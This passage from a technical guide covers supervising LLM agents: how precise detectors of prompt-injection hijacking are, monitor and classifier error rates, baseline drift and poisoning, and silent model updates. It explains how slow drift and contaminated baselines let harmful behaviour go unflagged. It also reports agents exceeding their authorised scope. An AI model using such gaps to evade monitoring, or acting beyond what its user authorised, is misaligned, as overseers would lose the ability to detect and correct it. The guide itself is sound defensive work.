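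Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki measured this effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. The attacks were prompt injections in tool results. The main data set, AgentDrift, contained 12,536 synthetic sessions of agents handling email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues fixed each trained detector's threshold in advance, at the level that flagged 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. They then used the precision formula to calculate how precise each detector would be if attacks were rarer than in the test set.

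One detector was a logistic regression that used the number of calls to each tool and ten other features, such as the lengths of the session and the tool results. It had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of 1,000 sessions were attacked, it would flag about 15 of the 20 attacked sessions and 188 of the 980 harmless ones. Its precision would therefore be 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

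| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without tool names | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 294 | 0.054 |
| Regression with tool names | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 203 | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 58 | 0.238 |
| Language-model monitor | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 233 | 0.073 |

The last two columns assume that 2% of sessions are attacked. The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the order of tool calls as well as the ten features. It is clearly the best of the four, but about three in four of its alerts would still be false. Its recall on the test set was well below the 80% that Abbasi and colleagues aimed for. They would have missed this shortfall if they had chosen the threshold on the test data.

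The language-model monitor is AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for checking whether each action serves the user's request, run here on an open Llama model. Another detector, which used the full text of each session, raised no false alerts. But it had largely learned the text templates that distinguish attacked from harmless sessions in this synthetic data, so its result is weak evidence about real agents.

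Published tests can make the same detectors look much better. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The regression with tool names would have a precision of 80% if half of all sessions were attacked, but 0.4%, or one correct alert in 250, if one in 1,000 were. The AUROC would be 0.879 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

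If 2% of sessions are attacked, the regression would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%, one-twelfth of its actual rate, to reach 50% precision. At its actual rate, its precision would be below 10% even if it caught every attack.

The problem is much older than AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion record would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with 70% recall would still be correct in 58% of its alarms. Axelsson also argued that operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, but he relied on research from power stations and factories because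 nobody had studied the question in computer security.

Axelsson's rate is per log record and the rate from Abbasi and colleagues is per session, so the two aren't comparable. This difference matters when a supervisor reads a vendor's figures. With a false-positive rate of only 0.4% per tool call, a harmless session of 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alert if errors were independent.

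### Which harmless sessions the agent has

The regression's precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. Of the 825 harmless sessions in the test set, 600 were ordinary and 225 were "hard negatives", which are easy to mistake for harmful sessions. The regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives.

| Harmless sessions | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked |
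|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

The precision changes threefold even though the detector, its threshold and the share of attacks stay the same. A team whose agents answer routine questions can therefore get very different precision from the same product than a team whose agents investigate security problems. Before buying a detector, an operator should ask what harmless sessions the vendor tested it on or, better, test it on a few hundred harmless sessions from the operator's own agents.

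Precision also depends on how the operator counts failed attacks. The regression flagged 21.8% of sessions in which an attack had failed, and Abbasi and colleagues scored these separately. A security team might welcome such alerts because they reveal that someone is planting instructions, but a team that only wants to find harm would count them as false alarms.

### What reviewers found at two companies

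Snowflake, a company that sells data software, has published the results of reviewing 610 of its own agent sessions that a detector had flagged.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 undecided sessions turn out to be real cases. Most of the harmless sessions were real-world hard negatives, involving work such as defensive security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks that uses the same commands as an attack. According to Snowflake, neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing whether someone had authorised the work.

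Snowflake designed the detector to find cyber misuse by people who direct an agent, not agents that misbehave on their own. In some confirmed cases, however, an agent had gone beyond the apparent scope of a request. The reviewers looked only at flagged sessions, so the number of missed cases, and therefore recall, is unknown. Snowflake also doesn't give the total number of sessions, so readers can't calculate the false-positive rate. It warns that these results don't measure accuracy in production.

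Snowflake separately mentions an accuracy of 98.2% with fast models. That figure is of little use unless we know what share of sessions were harmful, because if 2% were, a detector that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate.

By contrast, IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most one such alert per 10,000 sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level. An operator can therefore keep the number of alerts low at this scale, but a low number doesn't show that the monitor misses little. OpenAI's evidence on misses is that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, but cases that people notice without help are probably easier to detect.

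To estimate how much a detector misses, a supervisor can review a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. The sample needs to be large. If 300 such sessions are all harmless, the share of harmful ones is probably below 1%, but there could still be up to 100 missed cases among 10,000 unflagged sessions. The supervisor can get a better estimate of recall by adding realistic harmful sessions to the test data and counting how many the detector flags, at least for the kinds of harm the supervisor thought to include.

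### Combining a pattern change with an unexplained process

Precision rises if the supervisor requires two different signs of trouble. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are harmful. A baseline detector flags 70% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones. Reconciliation finds an unexplained process in 60% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones. If the two signs are independent within each group, both occur in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of harmful sessions (about 8 of 20) and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of harmless ones (about 5 of 980).

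| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual pattern | 14.0 | 98.0 | 12.5% |
| Unexplained process | 12.0 | 49.0 | 19.7% |
| Either | 17.6 | 142.1 | 11.0% |
| Both, if independent | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |

Requiring both signals makes most alerts correct, but it misses more than half of the harmful sessions. It would miss the coding agent's fully logged email, for example, because that involves no unexplained process. It's therefore better to review sessions with both signals first than to ignore all the others. A very high score on one signal should still be enough for an alert.

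The 63.2% figure assumes that the two signals are independent, which is often unrealistic. Installing a new software package can both change an agent's sequence of calls and start unlisted programs. Suppose that 40% of the harmless sessions with an unexplained process also have an unusual pattern. Both signals then occur in 2% of harmless sessions, four times the rate under independence. False alerts rise from 4.9 to 19.6, and precision falls to 30%. If every harmless session with an unexplained process also had an unusual pattern, precision would be 14.6%, which is worse than using the unexplained process alone.

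Abbasi and colleagues' results show this kind of dependence. Both regressions and the sequence model flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary sessions, so if one of them flags a harmless session, the others are more likely to flag it too. Changing the model behind a monitor doesn't remove the problem. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with a Llama model and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo, another set of agent sessions, and the two versions' decisions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement comes from both versions correctly flagging most of the real attacks, but two monitors with the same prompt and the same information are still far from independent.

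Signals from different sources are more promising. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one check that scans tool results for planted instructions and another that evaluates the agent's actions without access to those results. Text in the results that deceives the agent therefore can't directly affect the second check. Combining a baseline built from the trace with the kernel's record of processes has a similar advantage.

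A supervisor can measure the dependence between the two signals in a sample of harmless sessions. The share of sessions with both signals should be close to the product of their separate rates if the signals are independent. If the share is four times that product, as in the example, the supervisor should look for a common cause. If the cause is package installation, a better list of expected child processes may remove many of the shared false alerts.

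### Ranking alerts by possible harm

Reviewers who can't check every alert should start with the actions that could do the most damage. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded flagged sessions from 0 to 10 for harm. A reversible change to a local scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates agents that exceeded their task from those that did as they were told.

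An operator can rank alerts by multiplying the estimated probability of a real problem by its possible harm. An alert with a 5% probability and a harm of 9 scores 0.45, slightly more than one with a 40% probability and a harm of 1, which scores 0.40. The numbers are rough and the harm scale has no natural unit, so the operator should adjust the scale until the ranking looks sensible.

Ranking alerts doesn't change the precision of the whole list, but it can raise the precision of the part that people read. For example, the regression produces 203 alerts, of which 15 are true. If 150 of the false alerts and three of the true ones come from sessions that made only reversible changes inside a sandbox, ranking those last leaves 50 alerts to read first, of which 12 are true. Precision rises from about 7.4% for the whole list to 24% for those 50. The three true alerts ranked last can wait for a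 weekly review.

### A second review

A second, slower review of every alert can remove many false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user, works this way. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model examines the action again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic reports error rates for this system.

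| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With second review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, the second review would raise precision from about 1% to about 17%. But a review that examines only flagged actions can't catch overeager actions the filter missed, and it adds mistakes of its own. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic tested only 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

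A human second reviewer may do worse than a classifier. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent that asked for permission before running commands. Each tester was shown one clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% rejected it, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits Axelsson's concern that people stop paying attention when almost every warning is a false alarm.

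The comparison favours a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose job is to investigate alerts, with the full record and no other task to finish, would probably do better than someone interrupted while coding. It still makes sense to give each reviewer a short queue.

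## Keeping the baseline trustworthy

A baseline describes how an agent behaved during a certain period. It is misleading if the agent has since changed or gained tools the baseline doesn't cover, or if some of the sessions used to build it were harmful. A baseline that updates itself can also follow a slow change so closely that the change never triggers an alarm.

| Problem | Typical sign | Remedy |
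|---|---|---|
| A new model, prompt, tool or stored memory | Many sessions change at about the same time, or one user's sessions differ from everyone else's | Run the same tasks on the old and new versions |
| Tools missing from the baseline | A growing share of calls goes to unfamiliar tools, and alerts increase | Rebuild the baseline and check the threshold on current sessions |
| Harmful sessions in the baseline | A session known to be harmful gets a normal score | Review sessions, delay their admission and keep a trusted set |
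| Slow change | Each session resembles the last few but not those of months ago | Keep a frozen reference beside the adaptive one |

### Updates that nobody announces

Operators normally know when they change a prompt or add a tool, but the provider of a hosted model can point the same model name at a newer version without telling anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

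Requesting a specific dated version of a model should prevent silent updates, but it may not always work. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a repeated experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o. One measure of how the model's evaluations shaped an agent's preferences averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, though a fault in the test software could also produce a zero in every run. This is a single case, and it doesn't involve tool use.

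The evidence in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is weaker. In a small manual test, a database function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure, but random variation could explain one failure equally well.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model's identifier and logging it with every decision. A supervisor can then see whether a change in tool use began when the model version changed. The provider may also change the model without changing its identifier, so it makes sense to run a few fixed tasks every day. If their results change on a day when the operator updated nothing, a change by the provider is a likely cause.

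The tutorial also points out that an update is more likely to break the format of a model's output than its reasoning. The supervisor should therefore first check that the logging still works.

### Running the same tasks on both versions

The supervisor can measure the effect of an update by running a fixed set of tasks on the old and new versions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a small set of tests covering core workflows and earlier failures after any change to the model, prompt templates, retrieval method or main documents. For an agent, these tests should also run after any change to its tools, harness or stored memories.

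*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fresh set of tasks as well, since a fixed set gradually stops resembling the agent's current work. It also defines a simple measure of change:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *x* is a task, *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome with version *t*, and Pr is the probability over all tasks. The outcome could be whether the agent answered, refused, asked a person or took an action. If 200 tasks have 12 different outcomes, *D* is 6%. Those 12 tasks need inspection, but some may have improved. *D* also misses any change within one type of outcome, such as an email that goes to a different recipient.

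A comparison of tool use needs a control, because an agent may act differently each time even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites earlier work in which unchanged chat models gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Agents probably vary more, since Mehta's agents often took different sequences of actions on the same question.

The supervisor should therefore run the old version twice and the new version once. Suppose the order of tool calls differs between the two old runs on 60 of 200 tasks. If it differs between the old and new versions on 64 tasks, the update has had no clear effect on the order, whereas a difference on 110 tasks would indicate a large effect.

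The supervisor should also compare results task by task. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse, and that no single signal, such as the model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones. An update that fixes 30 tasks and breaks 10 raises the average, but those 10 may include every task that involves a payment.

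Rerunning tasks can be expensive or have real effects, such as sending another email. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests giving the new model stored tool results from past sessions instead of making live calls, and comparing its behaviour over a batch of 50 cases. This works well until the new model makes a call that isn't in the recording. There is then no stored result to return, so the rest of the task has to run in a sandbox.

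When an update changes several components at once, *Chronicle* (2026) can help separate their effects. It reruns chosen parts of a recorded session with new code and takes everything else from the recording. A developer can then check whether one change fixes a failure. The published test covers only six recorded failures, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often it would work.

### How many runs a comparison needs

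*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) labels each comparison as pass, fail or inconclusive. The inconclusive label is important because a few successful runs can't rule out a moderate decline.

Bhardwaj estimates that it takes about 100 runs of a task to detect a fall of ten percentage points in its success rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. For 50 tasks at $5–15 per run, that would cost $25,000–75,000 per update. The estimate fits a fall from 90% to 80% if the supervisor already knows the old rate exactly. If the supervisor has to measure both rates, it needs a little over 200 runs of each version.

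Behavioural fingerprints may reduce this cost. A fingerprint is a short list of numbers that describes a whole session, including its pattern of tool use, so each run provides more information than a pass-or-fail result. In Bhardwaj's tests, fingerprints detected 86% of changes, while pass-or-fail results detected none. However, these are one developer's results for his own tool. A changed fingerprint also shows that behaviour has changed but not whether it is worse.

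Most operators can start by running 50 tasks a few times each and reading every task whose tools or critical arguments changed. They can save the 100-run comparison for tasks where a small decline would have serious consequences.

### When a stored memory changes a tool call

An agent's behaviour can change without a software update. Many agents store facts about their users between sessions, and in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether remembered personal preferences affect unrelated work tasks. In one scenario, an agent that remembers its user likes to skim novels has to merge a large product catalogue, and it may choose a quick check of the data when the task requires a comprehensive one.

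Dabas and colleagues created 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five personal traits and seven professional fields. The traits included impatience, frugality and risk tolerance. Each agent handled each scenario five times with no memories, five times with neutral memories and five times with memories that reflected the trait. A rule-based program then counted the critical arguments that had changed from their no-memory value to a worse one.

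In all eight models, the trait memories changed many more arguments than the neutral ones. On average, 38–83% of arguments changed for the worse with trait memories, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% with neutral memories. This difference shows that most of the effect came from what the memories contained, not from the presence of memories.

The effect persisted with three common memory systems that automatically select what to store and retrieve. These systems often removed the personal context, so a remark about cheap holiday flights could become a general preference for the cheapest option. Nothing would then indicate to the model that the preference was irrelevant.

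Part of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" appearing in both a memory and a tool's list of options. Dabas and colleagues removed this overlap by moving each set of memories to a different scenario for the same trait. The difference between trait and neutral memories fell from 0.742 to 0.632 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 with GPT-5.4. Shared words therefore explain more than half of the effect in GPT-5.4 but only a small part in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

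These figures show how susceptible the agents are, not how often this happens in ordinary use, because a language model revised each scenario over four attempts to produce the largest possible effect. Each scenario also had only one tool, so the study doesn't show whether memories affect which tool an agent chooses.

Real tools can have the same weakness. Dabas and colleagues scanned the descriptions of 6,062 public tools and flagged 608 (10%) as susceptible. They then tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools in isolation, and produced the effect in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one test, memories of a user's relaxed attitude to risk led a model to make a new code repository public when it should have been private. The scan is useful for deciding which tools to check first, but unflagged tools can still be susceptible. If the 6% rate in the unflagged sample holds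 for all 5,454 unflagged tools, more than 300 of them are susceptible.

Neither of the two defences tested was enough. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still above the 0.07 for neutral memories. The other defence, a filter, removed every harmful memory from the 105 scenarios, where personal and professional matters were clearly separate. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

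A baseline of tool names would miss a change in arguments caused by stored memories, because the agent still calls the usual tool. A typical sign is one user's agent choosing different arguments from everyone else's for the same kind of task. To find the cause, the supervisor can repeat the task several times with and without the stored memories, which requires saving a copy or fingerprint of them at the start of every session. For critical arguments, a declared rule, such as requiring new repositories to be private, is more reliable because it works whatever caused the agent to choose otherwise.

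### Tools that the baseline has never included

Tool coverage is the share of observed calls whose tool also appeared in the data used to build the baseline. If an agent makes 1,000 calls in a week and 480 use tools from the baseline, coverage is 48%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi and colleagues measured how falling coverage affects trained detectors. They hid a random selection of the 103 tool names from the detectors during testing and left everything else in the sessions unchanged.

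| Detector | AUROC as coverage fell from 100% to 0% | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without tool names | 0.830 throughout | 0.284 throughout |
| Regression with tool names | 0.879 to 0.787 | 0.192 to 0.657 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 to 0.674 | 0.045 to 0.737 |
| Sequence model trained with masked names | 0.943 to 0.794 | Between 0.053 and 0.070 |

The sequence model trained without masked names scored higher than both regressions when all the tools were familiar, but lower than both when none were. The rankings changed between 78% and 48% coverage. At 48%, the regression with tool names scored 0.825, no better than the regression without them. An operator who replaces half of an agent's tools may therefore find that the most sophisticated detector no longer performs best.

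False alerts are a more immediate problem. Of 980 harmless sessions, the sequence model would flag about 44 at full coverage and 722 at zero coverage.

Both detectors failed because they received inputs that had never occurred in training. The sequence model uses one code for any unknown tool, but every tool in the training data was known, so the model never learned how to treat that code. The regression counts calls to each known tool. If all the counts are zero, its formula adds a constant that raises every session's estimated odds of being an attack. In tests on entirely new domains, this constant multiplied those odds by about five to seven.

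Masking tool names during training largely fixes the sequence model. For each tool call in the training data, Abbasi and colleagues replaced the name with the code for unknown tools with 20% probability, so the model learned to use the rest of the session. This kept its false-positive rate low and didn't reduce its performance with familiar tools. But its AUROC still fell to 0.794 at zero coverage, below that of the simple regression without tool names.

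A new threshold can also make the workload manageable, but it can't restore a detector's ability to tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled sessions from a new domain and set the threshold so that each detector raised as many alerts as before. The false-positive rate of the regression with tool names fell from 0.50–0.72 to 0.22–0.31. The sequence model, with its threshold set the same way, detected only 12–27% of the attacks, assuming that 2% of sessions were attacked.

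These results come from synthetic sessions. On recorded sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark, leaving out one group of tasks and its tools didn't consistently reverse the order of the two regressions. The coverage at which the rankings cross will probably differ between agents, but coverage is still worth calculating every day. It's reasonable to retest the detector when coverage falls below about 80%, since the rankings in the synthetic data hadn't yet crossed at 78%.

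Renaming a tool also reduces coverage, even if the tool works as before. The supervisor can link the new name to the old one after checking that the tool accepts the same arguments and has the same effects. A new tool with no equivalent needs new sessions. Until there are enough, the supervisor can use declared limits on the tool's arguments and destinations instead of a learned baseline.

### Moving a detector to other agents

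A trained detector that an operator buys or reuses from another team may not work on the operator's own agent. Abbasi and colleagues trained five types of detector on the AgentDrift data and tested them on AgentDojo, where only 7.5% of the calls used tools the detectors had seen in training. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, so the detectors did no better than chance.

The same types of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo data was learnable. But much of what the detectors learned was specific to one collection of data. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successfully attacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector can score almost perfectly there by finding those phrases and be useless on other data.

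AlignmentCheck, the language-model monitor that checks whether each action serves the user's request, did much better. It was not trained on either collection and scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with an open Llama model. Its developers had tested the prompt on AgentDojo, so this score may be somewhat too high.

Even so, most of its alerts would be false if 2% of sessions were attacked. With the Llama model, it flagged 90.0% of attacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, so only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct (its precision). With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision was 32.0% on AgentDojo but only 5.4% on AgentDrift. The 32.0% figure is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%) because the test included only 392 harmless sessions.

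A general monitor is therefore a better starting point for a new agent than a detector trained on someone else's sessions, but it still needs to be tested on a few hundred local sessions before anyone relies on its alerts. A team that moves its own detector to another of its agents should run the same test.

### Harmful sessions in the baseline

A baseline treats whatever is common as normal. Suppose a supervisor builds one from 1,000 sessions and sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 1%, or ten sessions. If an unwanted behaviour occurs in 2% of the sessions, or 20, at least half of those will pass as normal. More will pass if some of the ten flagged sessions are unusual but harmless.

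If the threshold flags a share *a* of the baseline sessions and the behaviour occurs in a larger share *c*, at least 1 − *a*/*c* of the sessions with that behaviour will go unflagged. When *a* is 1% and *c* is 5%, at least 80% go unflagged. A better scoring method can't change this limit. The supervisor has to remove those sessions from the baseline or set the threshold with a cleaner set.

Harmful sessions in the baseline also lower the surprise scores of similar actions later. In the earlier transition table, a network call after a read had 6.7 bits of surprise because it had never occurred in 100 observations. If harmful sessions added five such calls, its probability would rise to 6/110 and its surprise would fall to 4.2 bits.

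The most direct remedy is to review the training period. The supervisor should exclude sessions with unexplained processes, unresolved alerts or gaps in their records until someone has examined them. A person should then read the highest-scoring sessions and a random sample of the rest. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of the sessions being sampled, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including it, but this helps only if the reviewer recognises the behaviour as harmful.

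The supervisor could hold each new session for 30 days before adding it to the baseline, which gives investigators time to find problems. If an investigator discovers in the third week that a poisoned instruction file has been affecting an agent, the supervisor can remove the affected sessions before they enter the baseline. However, the baseline is then always a month behind, so after a major update the operator may have to begin with sessions from test tasks.

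A trusted reference set contains sessions that a person has checked in full, preferably from tasks with known inputs in a controlled environment. It should also include some realistic harmful sessions. Before a new baseline is used, it should give the harmless sessions normal scores and flag at least as many of the harmful ones as the old baseline did. If it misses a harmful session that the old baseline flagged, something in the new data has probably made that behaviour look normal.

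Features that outsiders can influence are weak evidence that a session is harmless, so they shouldn't be enough to admit it to the baseline.

### Letting small baselines vote

If there are too many sessions to read, software can do some of the cleaning. *Casting out Demons*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, describes a method for network traffic that could also work for tool calls. It relies on attacks often appearing in only a small part of a long training period.

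1. They divided 300 hours of real web traffic into three-hour slices and built a small model of normal traffic from each, which gave 100 models.
2. Each model judged every packet (a small unit of network data) in the next 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal.
3. If the share of models that judged a packet abnormal exceeded a limit, they removed the packet from the training data.
4. They built the final model from the remaining packets and tested it on another 100 hours.

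If an attack occurred in only three of the slices, up to three models would classify it as normal, and the other 97 could vote to label it abnormal.

Without this cleaning, the detector Anagram found none of the attacks in the traffic from three servers, because its training data contained the same kind of attack. With the cleaning, it found all of them, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.34%. A second detector, Payl, improved its detection rate from 0–64% to 61–87%, so cleaning the data doesn't make up for a detector's weaknesses. Cretu and colleagues chose the voting limit that gave the best results, which makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

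The method fails if the harmful behaviour runs through the whole training period. When Cretu and colleagues added one attack to every slice, Anagram found only 29–38% of the attacks. They suggest that different sites exchange models of their abnormal traffic, since the same attack is unlikely to have affected all of them for the same period. An operator with several teams could check whether behaviour that looks normal for one team's agent is abnormal for comparable agents on other teams.

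Agents produce far less data than web servers, so each slice would have to cover days or weeks. Voting would also reject legitimate work that happens rarely, such as a quarterly report. A person should review the rejected sessions before deleting them, or the final baseline will flag that report every time.

### A baseline that follows the agent

Supervisors often update a baseline automatically to keep up with legitimate changes. NIDES, an intrusion detector described in slides from SRI, updated its user profiles every day and gradually reduced the influence of older data. According to the slides, someone can defeat this approach by moving slowly to a new norm.

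A simple adaptive baseline is a running average. After each session, the supervisor calculates

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest value.

Suppose the measure is the shell's share of an agent's calls, which starts at 5% and normally varies between sessions with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The share then rises by 0.05 standard deviations per session. Each session widens the gap between the latest value and the average by that amount, and each update to the average closes a tenth of the gap. The gap stops growing at 0.5 standard deviations, because a tenth of it then equals the 0.05 added each session.

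| Session | Shell calls | Distance from the running average | Distance from the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 7.5% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.50 | 5 |
| 200 | 15% | 0.50 | 10 |

The distances are in standard deviations and leave out random variation. After 200 sessions, the agent uses the shell three times as much as before, but its use in each session is only half a standard deviation above the running average. A threshold of three standard deviations would never detect the trend.

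A smaller weight makes the average follow more slowly. With a weight of 0.01, the gap would eventually grow to 5. But after a legitimate update, the average would take hundreds of sessions to settle, and the supervisor would get false alerts until it did.

It's better to keep a frozen reference beside the adaptive one. The frozen reference comes from an approved period and changes only when a person replaces it. In the example, the distance from it would reach three standard deviations at session 60. The cumulative-sum test described earlier, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, would raise an alarm at about session 23 if it used the frozen reference.

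Using both references also helps explain an alert.

| Distance from the adaptive reference | Distance from the frozen reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No important change in this measure |
| Large | Large | A sudden change, such as an update |
| Small | Large | A slow change, or an earlier change that the average has absorbed |
| Large | Small | A sudden return to old behaviour, perhaps after a rollback |

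A slow change may be legitimate. A growing project has more tests to run, and a team may gradually give an agent harder work. Comparison with the frozen reference can't distinguish these cases from a problem, but it prompts someone to look for the cause.

Replacing the frozen reference too readily would recreate the original weakness. If a reviewer approves a change of one standard deviation every month, the agent's behavior can shift by 12 standard deviations in a year without any approval looking unreasonable. Reviewers should therefore compare each proposed reference with the first one as well as the most recent one.

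### A routine for changing baselines

STIG Viewer's *V-251341* (2024), a copy of a US defence rule for intrusion detectors, requires operators to rebuild baselines periodically and when they expect activity to change significantly. Agent operators can treat each baseline like a software release.

1. **Version it.** Give the baseline a number and store it where the agent can't write. Record the agent's model, prompt, harness, tools and memory settings, the dates of the sessions, the reasons for excluding any of them, and the alert threshold. Keep the features of each session, so that someone can rebuild the baseline or score old sessions again.
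2. **Test it.** Run the fixed tasks, score the trusted reference set, calculate tool coverage, and compare the proposal with the previous and the original baselines.
3. **Approve it.** Someone other than the person who changed the agent should review the differences and sign off. The approval should state which changes are acceptable and why.
4. **Set an expiry date.** Three months may suit an agent whose work changes little. A new model, a major change to its tools or low coverage should end the baseline's validity earlier.
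5. **Prepare to roll it back.** Keep the previous versions of the agent and the baseline together. If the operator restores an old model but keeps the new baseline, normal sessions may raise alerts.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for a new model version. The operator suspends the agent immediately, discards the old baseline and the sessions collected for comparison with it, and reinstates the agent only after a new baseline passes its checks. This makes sense for an agent that can move money or change a production system. For a coding agent in a sandbox, the operator could let work continue under declared limits while collecting new sessions, and have a person review more of them than usual. In either case, the old sessions are worth archiving because an investigator may need them later.

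Rolling back a contaminated baseline also requires rescoring past sessions. Suppose a supervisor discovers in August that a baseline approved in May included harmful sessions. The contaminated baseline may have let similar sessions pass, so the supervisor should restore the last baseline that passes the trusted tests and use it to rescore every session since May. If the agent's model or tools have changed since then, the old baseline will flag many harmless sessions too, so the supervisor can start with the flagged sessions that most resemble the harmful ones found in the May baseline.

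## Investigating an alert, with two incidents

After an alert, an investigator has to find out what happened and decide whether the agent may keep running, often before the facts are clear. A sensible order is to preserve the evidence that will soon disappear, trace the activity to its origin, test harmless explanations, look for the same sign in other sessions, and then decide. If the activity could be causing serious damage, the investigator should stop it first.

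### Preserving what will disappear

| Evidence | When it can disappear | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | Within seconds or minutes | List them before blocking the network |
| Memory and open files of a running process | When the process ends | Freeze the agent's control group, then copy the memory |
| Temporary files | When someone deletes or resets the container | Copy the disk |
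| Provenance labels held in memory | At a restart | Export them |
| Logs at a provider or the network exit | After days or weeks | Ask the log's keeper to suspend deletion |

Freezing is usually the best way to stop an agent, because it pauses the local processes and leaves their memory intact. Killing them destroys the memory, and deleting the container destroys the files as well. But a freeze doesn't stop scheduled jobs outside the control group or programs on other machines, and remote services may close their connections while the agent is frozen.

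The investigator should store the copies where the agent can't write, hash each one, and note who made the copy and when. Keeping a list of the investigator's own commands also helps, since they will appear in the same records as the agent's. Copies of memory often contain passwords, so few people should have access to them.

Records already stored off the machine take the least work to preserve. *Airlock* (2026), a design for confining agents, logs every file access and network connection and anchors the records in an append-only ledger outside the device. It also links the records to the policies in force, so an investigator can later check what the agent was allowed to do. The paper calls this log tamperproof, which is reasonable for entries written before a break-in but not for later ones.

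### Tracing the activity to its origin

An investigator can use process ancestry, control groups and provenance labels to trace a suspicious process back to a tool call. The investigator then needs the application trace to find out what led to the call.

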